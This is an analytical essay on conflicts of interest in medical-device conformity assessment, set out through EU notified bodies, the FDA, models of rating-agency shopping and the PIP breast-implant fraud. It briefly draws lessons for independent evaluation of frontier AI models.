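# Developer-chosen assessors and regulator coaching: what medical devices show about frontier AI evaluation

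## Who checks a medical device before it is sold, and who pays?

Governments require an outside check on many products before they can be sold. The outside body that checks a product or its developer, called the assessor, can be a government agency but is often a private company. In many schemes that use private assessors, the manufacturer chooses and pays the assessor. When a government agency does the checking, its staff may also tell manufacturers beforehand what evidence to submit. Medical devices are useful for studying both arrangements. The European Union leaves most device checks to private assessors that compete for manufacturers' business. In the United States, a federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is responsible for the checks. It advises companies before they apply and lets private reviewers do part of the work for some products.

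Medical devices range from sticking plasters and syringes to medical apps, body scanners, pacemakers and knee replacements. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cites a World Health Organization estimate of two million kinds on the world market. No regulator could examine them all with equal care, so both systems sort devices by risk and focus most of their effort on the riskiest.

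### The European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, took effect in May 2021. It sorts devices into four classes based on their intended purpose and inherent hazards: I (low risk), IIa (low to medium), IIb (medium to high) and III (high). Before selling a device, the manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the product meets the legal requirements, and then put the CE mark on it. A device with this mark can be sold anywhere in the EU.

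For most class I devices, the manufacturer declares that the product complies. From class IIa upwards, a notified body must take part. This is an organisation, usually private, that an EU member state has designated to assess products. Its staff audit the manufacturer's quality management system (its procedures for designing, making and monitoring products) and read the technical documentation, which includes test results and clinical evidence. How much they read depends on the class. Under Article 52 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, they need to read the file of only one representative device per category in class IIa, and one per generic device group in most of class IIb. Most class IIb implants and all class III devices get individual documentation reviews. Manufacturers can instead choose a route in which the notified body examines a specimen of the device and then checks production.

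The meaning of a CE mark is disputed. Harkin (2024), in *A qualitative study exploring policy-amenable factors influencing medical device-related patient safety*, argues that notified bodies only verify that the paperwork and the quality system are adequate, and that the mark does not mean a device is safe or effective. That reading is harsh, because the 2017 rules raised the amount of clinical evidence that manufacturers must gather, and a notified body can withhold a certificate if the evidence is poor. But Harkin is right that no public authority approves the typical device. The notified body issues the certificate, and the manufacturer applies the mark.

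Public authorities supervise the assessors. An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to the responsible authority in its own country. That authority inspects the applicant with a joint team, normally one expert from the Commission and two from other member states. The member state decides after hearing from a committee of national regulators, and other states then have 28 days to object. After designation, the national authority must audit the notified body on site at least once a year and re-examine a sample of its assessments. A joint team does a full re-assessment after three years and every fourth year after that.

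The Commission counted 51 notified bodies for medical devices in December 2025. A few of them issue a large share of the certificates. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, reports on its 41 members in *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). Two of them had issued more than 1,000 certificates each by the end of 2025, while 33 had issued fewer than 300 each.

Under Article 53, the manufacturer may apply to any notified body whose designation covers that type of device. The two sign a contract directly, and the manufacturer pays the notified body, which must publish its standard fees. The manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose any earlier refusal or withdrawn application. Notified bodies must record refusals and withdrawals in an electronic system that their competitors can consult. They may not tie assessors' pay to results,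 nor advertise that their assessments are quicker, easier or less stringent than a rival's. The drafters of that last ban evidently thought that notified bodies might otherwise compete on leniency.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation while keeping notified bodies in their present role, and the European Parliament was due to vote on the proposal in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

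### The United States

Congress created the American system in 1976. *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010), a critical account from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, describes its three classes. Most class I devices, which are low-risk, go on sale without review. Most class II devices need a 510(k), named after a section of the law. Most class III devices, which are high-risk or novel, need premarket approval.

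In a 510(k), the company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate, rather than prove directly that the device works. FDA reviewers compare the intended use and technology of the two devices. The technology may differ if the differences raise no new issues of safety or effectiveness. Hines and colleagues report that only 10–15% of submissions contained any clinical data. A cleared device can then serve as the predicate for the next one, so small differences add up. In 2008 the FDA cleared a test that identifies where in the body a tumour began. Its predicate was software that helps to diagnose autoimmune disease, and that software's predicate was a kit that screens for illicit drugs.

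Premarket approval is far more demanding. The company must provide evidence, generally from clinical trials, that gives reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective. In fiscal year 2006, the average review took 283 days, compared with 54 for a 510(k). A third route, De Novo classification, is for a new kind of device that has no predicate but whose risks the FDA can manage without premarket approval.

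Companies have paid the FDA for device reviews since Congress passed a user-fee law in 2002. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page lists $28,653 for a 510(k), $191,020 for a De Novo request and $636,732 for premarket approval. Small businesses pay a quarter of these amounts. Most device establishments also pay an annual registration fee, now $13,785.

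According to FDA's *FY 2025 MDUFA Financial Report*, user fees covered 60% of the cost of device review that year, up from 48% in 2021. The agency pools these fees, and they are "not fees-for-service". About two-thirds of the fee income came from registrations, which companies owe whether or not they have an application pending. A single applicant therefore has very little financial influence over its reviewer.

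Industry as a whole has more influence over the FDA than any single company does. The fee programme lapses unless Congress renews it every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with companies before each renewal. The current programme ends in September 2027. Some of the money depends on how the agency performs. In fiscal 2025 the FDA could raise an extra $17.3 million because it had met a goal for giving companies written feedback before they submit.

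The last American arrangement looks more like the European one. For some 510(k)s, a company can go to a third-party review organization, a private body that the FDA recognises to review submissions and recommend a decision. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the company chooses the reviewer and pays it a price the two agree on. The company then owes the FDA no fee for that submission. The FDA still makes the decision, and its staff have often redone the reviewer's work.

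### Choosing, paying and advising

Critics and defenders of these systems tend to argue about whether the assessor is "independent" of industry. That word covers at least three separate questions: who selects the assessor, who pays it, and who advises the applicant before submission.

| | Notified body (EU) | FDA reviewer (US) | Third-party review organization (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor? | The manufacturer, from those designated for that type of device | The FDA; the applicant has no say | The applicant, from those the FDA recognises |
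| Who pays the assessor? | The manufacturer, under a direct contract | Taxpayers and the device industry, through pooled fees | The applicant, under a direct contract |
| Who advises the applicant before it submits? | The notified body, on technical and regulatory points but not on design | The FDA, if the applicant asks | The FDA, if the applicant asks; the organisation may not design, make or sell devices |
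| Who makes the decision? | The notified body | The FDA | The FDA, after the organisation's recommendation |

Both a notified body and the FDA can fairly be called "industry-funded", but the difference in their incentives matters more. A notified body that turns a manufacturer away may lose that customer, along with the fees for later audits. An FDA reviewer who does the same loses nothing, because the company has already paid and has nowhere else in the country to go.

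The positions are nearly reversed on advice, where the EU is stricter than the US. In Annex VII, the European Parliament and Council bar notified bodies from selling consultancy on the design, construction, marketing or maintenance of the devices they assess, and bar new staff from working on former clients' files for three years. The same annex permits "exchanges of technical information and regulatory guidance" with applicants. In practice, guidance and consultancy can be hard to tell apart. Telling a manufacturer that its file lacks a fatigue test is presumably guidance, and telling it how to redesign the part so that it passes is consultancy, but much useful conversation falls between the two. The FDA has no such separation. It answers companies' questions about the applications it will judge, and counts doing this promptly as part of its job.

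An applicant that cannot choose its assessor can still have some influence over who judges it. Hines and colleagues describe ReGen's Menaflex, a collagen implant for damaged knee cartilage. The FDA first advised ReGen that the implant belonged in class III, and the company ran a randomised trial, which showed no benefit on any of its three main clinical measures. ReGen then switched to the 510(k) route, claiming that the implant was equivalent to surgical mesh. The FDA rejected its first two submissions and cleared the third in December 2008.

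The FDA's own inquiry the next year found that the agency had given way to heavy pressure from the company and its supporters in Congress. Managers had replaced several members of the advisory committee with clinicians from specialties thought more likely to favour the device, and an official had presented the agency's findings in place of the review team. Hines and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate weaknesses, so this one can't show how often this happens, but it does show that an applicant can influence the choice of judges without any legal right to select them. ReGen also chose its review route, and the one it chose had an easier test.

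### False passes and false refusals

An assessor can make two kinds of mistake. A false pass is approving a product that has a serious defect the assessment was meant to find. A false refusal is rejecting a product that has no such defect. A device can hurt people without its assessor having made either mistake, because the fault may have arisen later in production or the manufacturer may have hidden it, as the French breast-implant maker PIP hid its use of cheap silicone from its notified body.

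A manufacturer whose device is wrongly refused knows its product, has lost money, and can appeal or lobby. After a false pass, the manufacturer is content, the assessor does not know about the mistake, and the patient usually cannot tell. So the complaints that reach politicians are probably mostly about excessive strictness, regardless of which error is more common.

Some false passes come to light because the failure is obvious, as when a heart valve breaks. A device that does nothing is much harder to spot, because a patient who fails to improve may just have a stubborn illness. Hines and colleagues point out that trials of effectiveness are rare once a device is on the market. One of their cases is an implanted nerve stimulator for depression. The only randomised trial had found no significant benefit at ten weeks, yet the head of the FDA's device centre approved it, overruling more than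 20 of the agency's scientists and officials. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had its own money at stake and later concluded that it did not believe the device brought any treatment benefit. No injury or recall prompted that conclusion. The disagreement does not prove which body was right.

Secrecy makes counting even harder. Harkin notes that European law protects the data that notified bodies gather. Hines and colleagues could not estimate how common the problems they described were because the FDA does not release data on products it has not approved.

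Outsiders have only totals, which are poor evidence of how strictly notified bodies assess devices. *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* reports that by February 2025 manufacturers had made 28,489 applications under the Medical Device Regulation, and notified bodies had issued 12,177 certificates and refused 650 applications. These totals don't show whether 650 refusals is many or few. The main reasons for refusal, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, were an incomplete application (39%) and a product outside the scope of the body's designation (26%), neither of which is a finding that a device is unsafe.

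Even complete records of how often assessors refuse devices on safety grounds would not show how many defective devices they pass. Suppose one assessor receives 100 devices, five of them defective, and catches all five. Another receives 100, ten of them defective, and catches five. Both would publish the same figures, five refusals and 95 passes, although the second passed five defective devices. Telling the two assessors apart requires a back-check, in which someone else independently repeats part of the assessment on devices that passed.

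### Evaluating frontier AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models, and laws often define the category by the amount of computation used in training. An evaluation tests the model's abilities and behaviour, and sometimes the developer's safeguards. Testers may check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether its protections hold when users try to get round them. A false pass occurs when a model has a dangerous ability that the testers fail to draw out. Developers run many of these tests themselves and bring in outside evaluators for others. Only the developer can give an outsider access to an unreleased model, so it has a strong say in who the evaluator is. The developer, a government or a charity may pay for the skilled staff and computing time. Before testing starts, the two sides need to discuss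 which tests to run, with what access, and what result would be a cause for alarm, which gives the evaluator plenty of opportunity to advise the developer it is about to judge.

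## How could choosing and paying the assessor change what is found?

A manufacturer that picks and pays its assessor can affect the result without bribing anyone. It can look for a lenient assessor, or keep applying until one approves. It can reward or punish an assessor by giving or withholding future business, limit what the assessor sees, buy advice from it, and keep unfavourable findings private. Economists have modelled most of these tactics, often with credit rating agencies in mind, because bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds.

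### Shopping for leniency

Suppose a device has a serious defect, and three qualified assessors would catch it with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Their errors are independent. If the manufacturer applies to each in turn and nobody learns of the refusals, the device stays off the market only if all three catch the defect, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%.

| How the device gets its assessor | Chance of a false pass |
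|---|---|
| A regulator assigns one of the three at random | 33% |
| The manufacturer goes straight to the most lenient | 50% |
| The manufacturer applies to all three in turn, without disclosing refusals | 72% |
| All three must approve the device | 3% |

The manufacturer may not know about the defect. A company that sincerely believes the first assessor was wrong will apply to a second one, just as a cynical company would.

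Shopping for an assessor can work even if none is lenient. If three assessors each independently had a 0.8 probability of catching a defect, a defective product would pass 20% of the time with one assessor and 49% of the time if the developer applied to each in turn until one passed it. Skreta and Veldkamp's 2009 model of ratings shopping relies on this effect. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) describes the agencies in that model as reporting their findings truthfully. The noisier those findings are, the more a bond issuer can gain by shopping, as long as some investors take ratings at face value.

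The 72% figure assumes that each assessor's chance of missing the defect is independent of the others' and that the manufacturer changes nothing between applications. Either assumption may fail. Assessors who follow the same standards and run the same tests will tend to miss the same defects. If the most lenient assessor in the example misses everything that the other two miss, applying to all three gives the manufacturer no better chance of approval than applying to that one alone, and the figure falls to 50%. A refusal may also lead the manufacturer to fix the defect, in which case the assessment has worked.

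Competition has a similar effect in Bolton and colleagues' own model, where two truthful rating agencies serve the market worse than one because the second gives the issuer another chance to collect a good rating and hide a bad one. Competition is still better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. The best arrangement in the model is to make issuers buy a rating from both agencies, whatever the ratings turn out to be. This is like the last row of the table, which doesn't show how many sound devices would be blocked. If each assessor independently refuses 10% of sound devices, requiring three approvals would block about 27% of them.

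### Do buyers discount a friendly assessor?

One reason a manufacturer might still choose a strict assessor is that its approval, though harder to get, persuades more buyers (Lerner and Tirole, 2006, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*).

*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) models the assessor's decision mathematically. Users gain a + b + c from a product, where a is its known strength, b is a hidden quality that only the assessor will discover, and c is any concession the seller makes to users, such as a promise to license its patents. The assessor approves the product if a + b + c + απ is at least zero, where π is the seller's profit and α is the weight the assessor gives to it. An assessor with α = 0 cares only about users, and one with a higher α is friendlier to the seller. Users know α, and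 they adopt an approved product only if they expect to gain from it on average.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is −0.5, b is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and the seller makes no concessions and earns a profit of 1. An assessor with α = 0 approves the product only if b is at least 0.5, a 25% chance. With α = 0.5 the chance rises to 50%, and users still adopt because they break even on average. With α = 0.6 it rises to 55%, but users would lose on average, so they ignore the approval. The seller therefore chooses α = 0.5, the friendliest assessor that users will still believe. Half of the products this assessor approves leave users worse off. Even users who know exactly how friendly the assessor is can therefore only limit false passes, not prevent them.

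In theory, sellers of weaker products choose more credible assessors and make more concessions. Chiao and colleagues tested these predictions on nearly 60 standard-setting organisations, which endorse shared technical specifications. Organisations friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions, and more mature technologies tended to go to them. The link between friendliness and concessions was weaker in fields where few organisations competed.

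This reason to choose a strict assessor is much weaker for medical devices. A CE mark gives the same right to sell whichever notified body certified the device, so a manufacturer gains no extra legal right by passing a harder assessment. Hospitals could still prefer devices from strict notified bodies, but the published figures don't show which ones are strict.

### Repeat business

The manufacturer's choice of assessor matters more if the assessor adjusts its standards to be chosen. A lenient pass pays when the future fees the assessor would lose by refusing the client are greater than the loss it would suffer if the leniency came to light, multiplied by the chance of that happening. Suppose the client's future business is worth €2 million and exposure would cost the assessor €30 million. Leniency then pays if the chance of exposure is below about 6.7%.

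Bolton and colleagues derive the same kind of condition for a rating agency. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agency gets an imperfect private signal about its quality. The agency proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. No issuer buys a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one. If the fee exceeds the chance that a bad investment fails multiplied by the resulting loss to the agency's reputation, the agency rates everything as good. Otherwise it reports what it found.

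The model also predicts that an agency is more likely to inflate ratings when the issuer is a large or repeat client, and in boom years, when failures are rarer and more investors trust ratings without checking. Large or repeat clients were common before the financial crisis. Bolton and colleagues cite a finding by the US securities regulator that 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business in a sample of subprime mortgage securities.

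A notified body earns its fee for the current assessment whether or not it approves the device, so F consists of fees from later audits and from assessing the client's other products. Paying in advance does not change that. For outside evaluators of AI models, F also includes continued access to the developer's systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that an auditor may feel this access depends on favourable findings, so even an auditor that charges nothing could have a reason to be lenient.

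The assessor doesn't need to do this calculation consciously. If some assessors are lenient by habit and manufacturers tend to choose them, they will take business from stricter assessors, even if every assessor is honest.

### Scope, access and consulting

Even a strict assessor can judge only what it examines. Suppose it has a 0.8 chance of catching a defect when it examines the relevant part, but its contract excludes that part half the time. Its overall chance of catching the defect is then 0.4, lower than that of the most lenient assessor in the shopping example.

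Manufacturers can also choose what to give the assessor. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, give the example of Stiftung Warentest, a state-subsidised German organisation that tests consumer products. It used to order products directly from the makers, but began buying them from shops after it discovered that makers were manipulating the samples. Some assessors have no such alternative. Stahl and Strausz note that rating agencies need the issuer's own information to assess complex securities, whoever pays for the rating.

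An unreleased AI model is an extreme case because evaluators cannot buy it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises research showing that developers also decide what kind of access outsiders get, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Even if governments or charities paid the evaluators, developers would still control access.

Consulting adds to the problem. It increases F, because a refusal may also cost the assessor its advisory fees, and it can leave the assessor judging work it helped to design. A well-known example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron. According to Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Andersen took no direct bribes but allegedly received other lucrative business in exchange for its approval. Congress responded in 2002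 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which requires firms to separate accounting from consulting.

Strausz thinks the ban on consulting may have made things worse, because an assessor stays honest to protect its future profits and the ban reduces them. This effect is real, but the ban also stops clients from rewarding their assessors with consulting work, as Enron could reward Andersen. The net result depends on whether the assessor would lose the consulting income after a scandal or after an honest refusal. If a client can withdraw the income after a single refusal, it belongs in F and encourages leniency. If it comes from many clients who value the firm's good name, it belongs in L.

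Advice can also help an applicant find the exact pass mark. In an extension of Bolton and colleagues' model, an issuer that receives a bad rating splits the investment into a safer part, which it sells, and a riskier part, which it keeps. It makes the safer part just safe enough to earn a good rating. The part on sale is safer than the original investment, but investors who trust the rating overestimate its quality and overpay.

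### Selective disclosure

Some clients can commission an assessment and publish it only if they like the result. Rating agencies let clients do this before the financial crisis. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, as saying in 2008 that "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". He added that the market didn't know which agencies had looked at a deal without being hired to rate it.

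That year New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the three main agencies that issuers would pay before the analysis began. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate a rating, because it earns the same fee whatever the rating. The issuer can still withhold a bad rating and try another agency. Preventing that also requires automatic publication of every rating an issuer commissions.

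The two rules together give the best outcome the model allows, but only if the agency works equally hard however it is paid. An agency that already has its money may put in as little effort as possible, and issuers who foresee this won't hire it. Bolton and colleagues therefore want a regulator to check the agencies' methods too. Any scheme that pays assessors a fixed fee in advance would have the same problem, because it removes a reason to approve a bad product but doesn't give the assessor a reason to look hard for defects.

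### Reputation and liability

Assessors and their defenders usually reply that an assessor needs a good reputation to stay in business. Strausz models when this is enough to keep an assessor honest. In his model, a series of producers each sell one product whose quality only they know. Buyers discover the quality after buying it, and if an assessor certified it falsely, nobody trusts that assessor again. The assessor stays honest if a bribe is worth less to it than all the future profit it would lose.

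Suppose buyers value products at anywhere from 0 to 1, and checking them costs nothing. A monopoly assessor then earns most by charging 0.25. Half the producers apply, so its average profit is 0.125 per period. The maker of a poor product would pay up to 0.75 for a false top grade, which is six periods' profit for the assessor. If two assessors shared the market equally, the same bribe would be twelve periods' profit for either. Concern for reputation therefore deters bribery best when one assessor does all the work at a high price, and Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly. By this logic, the largest notified bodies have more to lose from a scandal than the small ones.

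Strausz also assumes that a bribe can be worth less to the assessor than it costs the client, as when the client has to offer extra business instead of cash. This makes honesty easier to sustain. Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, add that less precise certificates reduce the threat of capture because they limit the feasible bribes. A CE mark is an extremely imprecise certificate.

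Strausz's model assumes that buyers always discover the truth, which is the weak point in the argument from reputation. If they discovered it only one time in ten, the six periods' profit in the example would become sixty periods' profit. Bolton and colleagues similarly assume that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied, and they admit that this is difficult in practice. The truth is harder still to discover when a medical device does nothing, so reputation should protect patients less against useless devices than against ones that visibly fail.

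Liability raises L. Bolton and colleagues report that American rating agencies had won most of the cases against them, partly by arguing that ratings are free speech, and that Congress was debating whether to make them liable. To deter leniency worth €2 million, L must exceed €40 million if p is 5%, and €200 million if p is 1%. An assessor can't lose more than it and its insurers have, so increasing the penalty soon stops having any effect on a small firm. Back-checks raise p instead, so they can deter leniency even in a firm with little to lose.

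### The case for letting the seller pay

Stahl and Strausz argue that assessors serve buyers better when sellers pay them than when buyers do. They compare two markets that differ only in who buys the certificate. In both, the seller knows whether the product is good or poor, the buyer doesn't, and the assessor always tells the truth.

When sellers pay for certification, only those with good products find it worth buying. Buyers can infer that uncertified products are poor, so they know the quality of every product, including those that nobody has checked. When buyers pay, they can't infer anything from the lack of a certificate, so sellers of poor products can ask the price of a good one and hope that the buyer won't check.

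An assessor paid by buyers also has a bad incentive, because buyers pay for checks only when they are unsure of a product's quality. Suppose a quarter of products are good, worth 3 to the buyer and costing 1.8 to make. The rest are worth 1 and cost nothing to make, and checking costs the assessor nothing. The assessor makes the most money by setting a fee at which half of the products offered at the high price are poor and buyers check only half of the products offered at that price. Even a truthful assessor therefore profits from keeping its customers as uncertain as possible.

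Stahl and Strausz do not consider bribery or manipulation, and they find that buyer payment can do better when a subsidised assessor charges less than its costs. Later work has also weakened the claim that buyers can infer everything from a seller's silence. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, find that a profit-maximising assessor designs its service so that only some sellers learn their product's quality. Buyers then can't tell whether a seller without a certificate is hiding a bad result or never had the product tested. A regulator who wanted openness would choose a less precise test, because more sellers would take it.

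Stahl and Strausz consider only voluntary certificates, which is the biggest limitation in applying their argument to medical devices. The EU requires outside assessment for devices in class IIa and above, so buyers of those devices can't draw conclusions from a missing certificate. They depend entirely on the certificates that exist, and so on the honesty that Stahl and Strausz assume. The argument fits frontier AI better wherever outside evaluation is optional. Customers then have some reason to be suspicious of a developer that publishes no outside evaluation, provided they believe it could easily have obtained one.

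## What have EU notified bodies missed, and why?

The best-documented failure of a notified body involves Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), the French breast-implant maker mentioned earlier. A criminal investigation and years of lawsuits made public much that would normally have stayed confidential. That is enough evidence to examine why the assessor missed the problem and whether its dependence on the manufacturer's business contributed.

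### How PIP deceived its notified body

PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as its notified body in 1997. TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system, approved it that October, and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. The EU moved breast implants into class III in 2003, so TÜV Rheinland also had to examine the design file. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil cases, PIP submitted the file for its silicone gel implant on 25 February 2004. TÜV Rheinland issued the certificate on 15 March, 19 days later.

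The file named a medical-grade gel from an American supplier, NuSil. But in October 2002, the month TÜV Rheinland first renewed its approval of the quality system, PIP had started filling many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel that no regulator had approved. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited the factory regularly but always gave notice. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, lists eight visits between November 1998 and March 2006, three of them after the fraud began. Before inspections, PIP switched production back to the approved gel, and it showed the auditors only the paperwork for that gel. The French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin counts 13 checks at PIP up to January 2010, none of which found a breach of the rules.

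PIP's staff hid the fraud by deleting purchases of the unapproved gel from the company's computer records, but they made the mistake of leaving the records of NuSil purchases unchanged. Those records showed a steep fall from 2002 and no purchases in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years. TÜV Rheinland's auditors were in the factory from 24 to 26 November 2004 and later acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing department.

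PIP kept selling the implants for more than five years after that visit. The fraud emerged after doctors noticed unusually high rupture rates, according to an AP report in The Republic. The French health products agency inspected the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found the unapproved gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and a French court eventually convicted its managers of aggravated deception and fraud. The French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation.

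PIP sold nearly a million implants between 2001 and 2010. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, about 30,000 French women were affected, and more than 18,000 of them had had their implants removed by 2018. The reinsurer Gen Re (2019) estimated that there were more than 400,000 potential claimants worldwide, which is plausible if most women received two implants. Some of those women will have received the approved gel, since PIP used it in all its implants until late 2002 and in some afterwards.

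### Was the notified body to blame?

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had PIP implants fitted in December 2008 and removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The German courts asked the EU's highest court what the 1993 directive then in force required of a notified body.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. The directive allowed unannounced visits without requiring them. But if a notified body came across evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to deal with it. The Court also held that notified bodies' work is meant to protect patients, but left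 each country's law to decide whether patients could claim damages from them.

The ruling is hard to apply to PIP. A notified body did not have to read the purchasing records until it had reason for suspicion, but in this case the grounds for suspicion were in those records. German and French courts reached opposite conclusions.

The Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. It relied on the lower court's finding that TÜV Rheinland had seen no sign of trouble before she received her implants. Her lawyers cited a French regulator's report that they said showed PIP had needed special monitoring since 2002, but they raised it too late for the court to consider. They also argued that a high-risk implant whose filling is easy to swap is suspicious in itself. The judges replied that such a general risk is not evidence against a particular manufacturer.

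Three years later the same court left more room for such claims. A health insurer sought about €50,000 for operations on 26 women, and the Nuremberg appeal court had ruled that a notified body could not owe patients damages even if it had been careless. In *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen* (2020), the Bundesgerichtshof disagreed, holding that German device law exists partly to protect patients, so a notified body that breaks it can be liable to them. The judges sent the case back to Nuremberg without finding that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

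French judges had more evidence, because criminal investigators had examined PIP's records and questioned the auditors, but the courts still took a long time to agree. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation ordered a retrial in October 2018 (Hielard and Taix, 2018). The Aix court then changed its position in a separate group of cases. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and upheld an advance of €3,000 each for anxiety, but rejected claims from another 6,205 because their documents did not show that they had the certified model (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021).

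TÜV Rheinland appealed, arguing that purchases are hard to compare with production because PIP bought many materials, made several kinds of implant and might have been using up old stock. Those reasons could explain a modest shortfall, but they poorly explain a year with no purchases and three years' worth of production. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of negligence. It accepted that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly and justified a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming. Asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would also have shown that PIP was using something else.

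The French courts have still had to decide which women TÜV Rheinland must compensate. The Aix court had held it responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors could not have seen the anomaly until November 2004. The Cour de cassation therefore struck out that part of the judgment and sent the question to the appeal court in Lyon. The Paris appeal court had limited liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, and the Cour de cassation partly overturned that judgment on the same day. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac write in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) that the Cour de cassation held in two further rulings, in January and June 2024, that the certifier could be liable for not making inspections that might have revealed the defect.

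### Would an assessor that PIP did not pay have caught it?

In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland describes itself as a victim of a sophisticated fraud, and the French criminal courts agreed. It adds that its job was to check PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. This defence is partly right, because PIP also deceived inspectors from the French authorities, whom it neither chose nor paid. Both TÜV Rheinland and the authorities announced their visits, which gave PIP time to switch production and hide the gel.

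Fraud and weak legal duties are enough to explain why TÜV Rheinland missed the problem at PIP until November 2004. A notified body that did everything the directive required could have passed PIP in good faith. Rupture reports would not have helped much either. In the French proceedings, TÜV Rheinland cited a government report that put the cumulative rupture rate of PIP's gel implants at around 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, about the same as for other makers' implants, with an increase only at the end of 2009.

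After that visit the auditors had access to records showing that PIP could not be making its implants from the approved gel. They needed only to compare two numbers and ask a question, which required no extra legal powers or laboratory. This looks more like poor auditing than weak law, though leniency towards a client would look the same from outside. The courts did not have to decide whether the auditors were careless or lenient, because carelessness was enough for liability.

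Payment could more plausibly explain the lack of surprise visits. The directive allowed them, but TÜV Rheinland made none in the ten years that the Court of Justice examined. Unannounced visits cost money and irritate clients, and a manufacturer that dislikes them can look for a notified body that doesn't make them, so competition for clients would discourage them when they are optional. But a public inspectorate with a tight budget might skip optional visits too, and nobody has produced evidence that PIP threatened to leave or that TÜV Rheinland worried about losing it. The EU has since made unannounced audits compulsory, so notified bodies can no longer choose to skip them, whatever the motive.

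The threat of damages was probably a weak deterrent in 2004, when it was unclear whether patients could sue a notified body. The sums became large only later. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that the Aix court awarded 13 women between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each, an average of €16,555. If all 13,456 women whose claims the court had accepted received that average, the bill would be about €223 million. A notified body that expected to pay that much would have had a strong reason to question a year without gel purchases.

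### A mandarin net and nine real meshes

Journalists have also tested notified bodies with fake medical devices. The BMJ and the Daily Telegraph did this in 2012 with an invented hip implant. In 2014 the Dutch television programme Radar presented the netting that shops sell mandarins in as a surgical mesh. Carl Heneghan, a professor of evidence-based medicine at Oxford, wrote a report on the netting's advantages. Radar's team took the file to TÜV Austria, posing as a company called iSolve Medical, and secretly filmed the meeting. According to the Wisbech Standard, an English local newspaper, the footage shows staff examining the report and then saying they foresaw "no problem" with a CE mark.

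TÜV Austria disputed the programme's account in *Rectificatie televisie-uitzending 'Radar'* (2014). It said it had given the visitors a list of 14 objections, which the programme showed for about 20 seconds without explanation. According to TÜV Austria, the clinical evaluation was not systematic, the risk analysis was missing, and nothing showed that the mesh met basic legal requirements such as sterility. It said it had asked for a sample several times and never got one, and had done only a first review of the documents. It added that its quotation for the full assessment listed at least 80 hours of work and the use of technical experts, but that nobody had ordered the assessment.

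TÜV Austria named four organisations that Radar had visited, including itself and BSI, a large British notified body. BSI replied, in Radar's *Reactie*, that its part of the footage came from a training course and lasted less than three minutes out of three days. If so, those scenes do not show how BSI assesses devices.

The test of the mandarin net ended before the stages most likely to expose it, so it was not a false pass. An on-site audit would presumably have failed a company that had no factory. The film does show how a notified body spoke to a prospective customer that had not yet ordered the main part of the work. A seller in that position has an obvious reason to be encouraging, and in this case the fact that customers choose and pay their notified body is a good explanation for what the cameras recorded. But a friendly first meeting is weak evidence of what the notified body would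 have decided.

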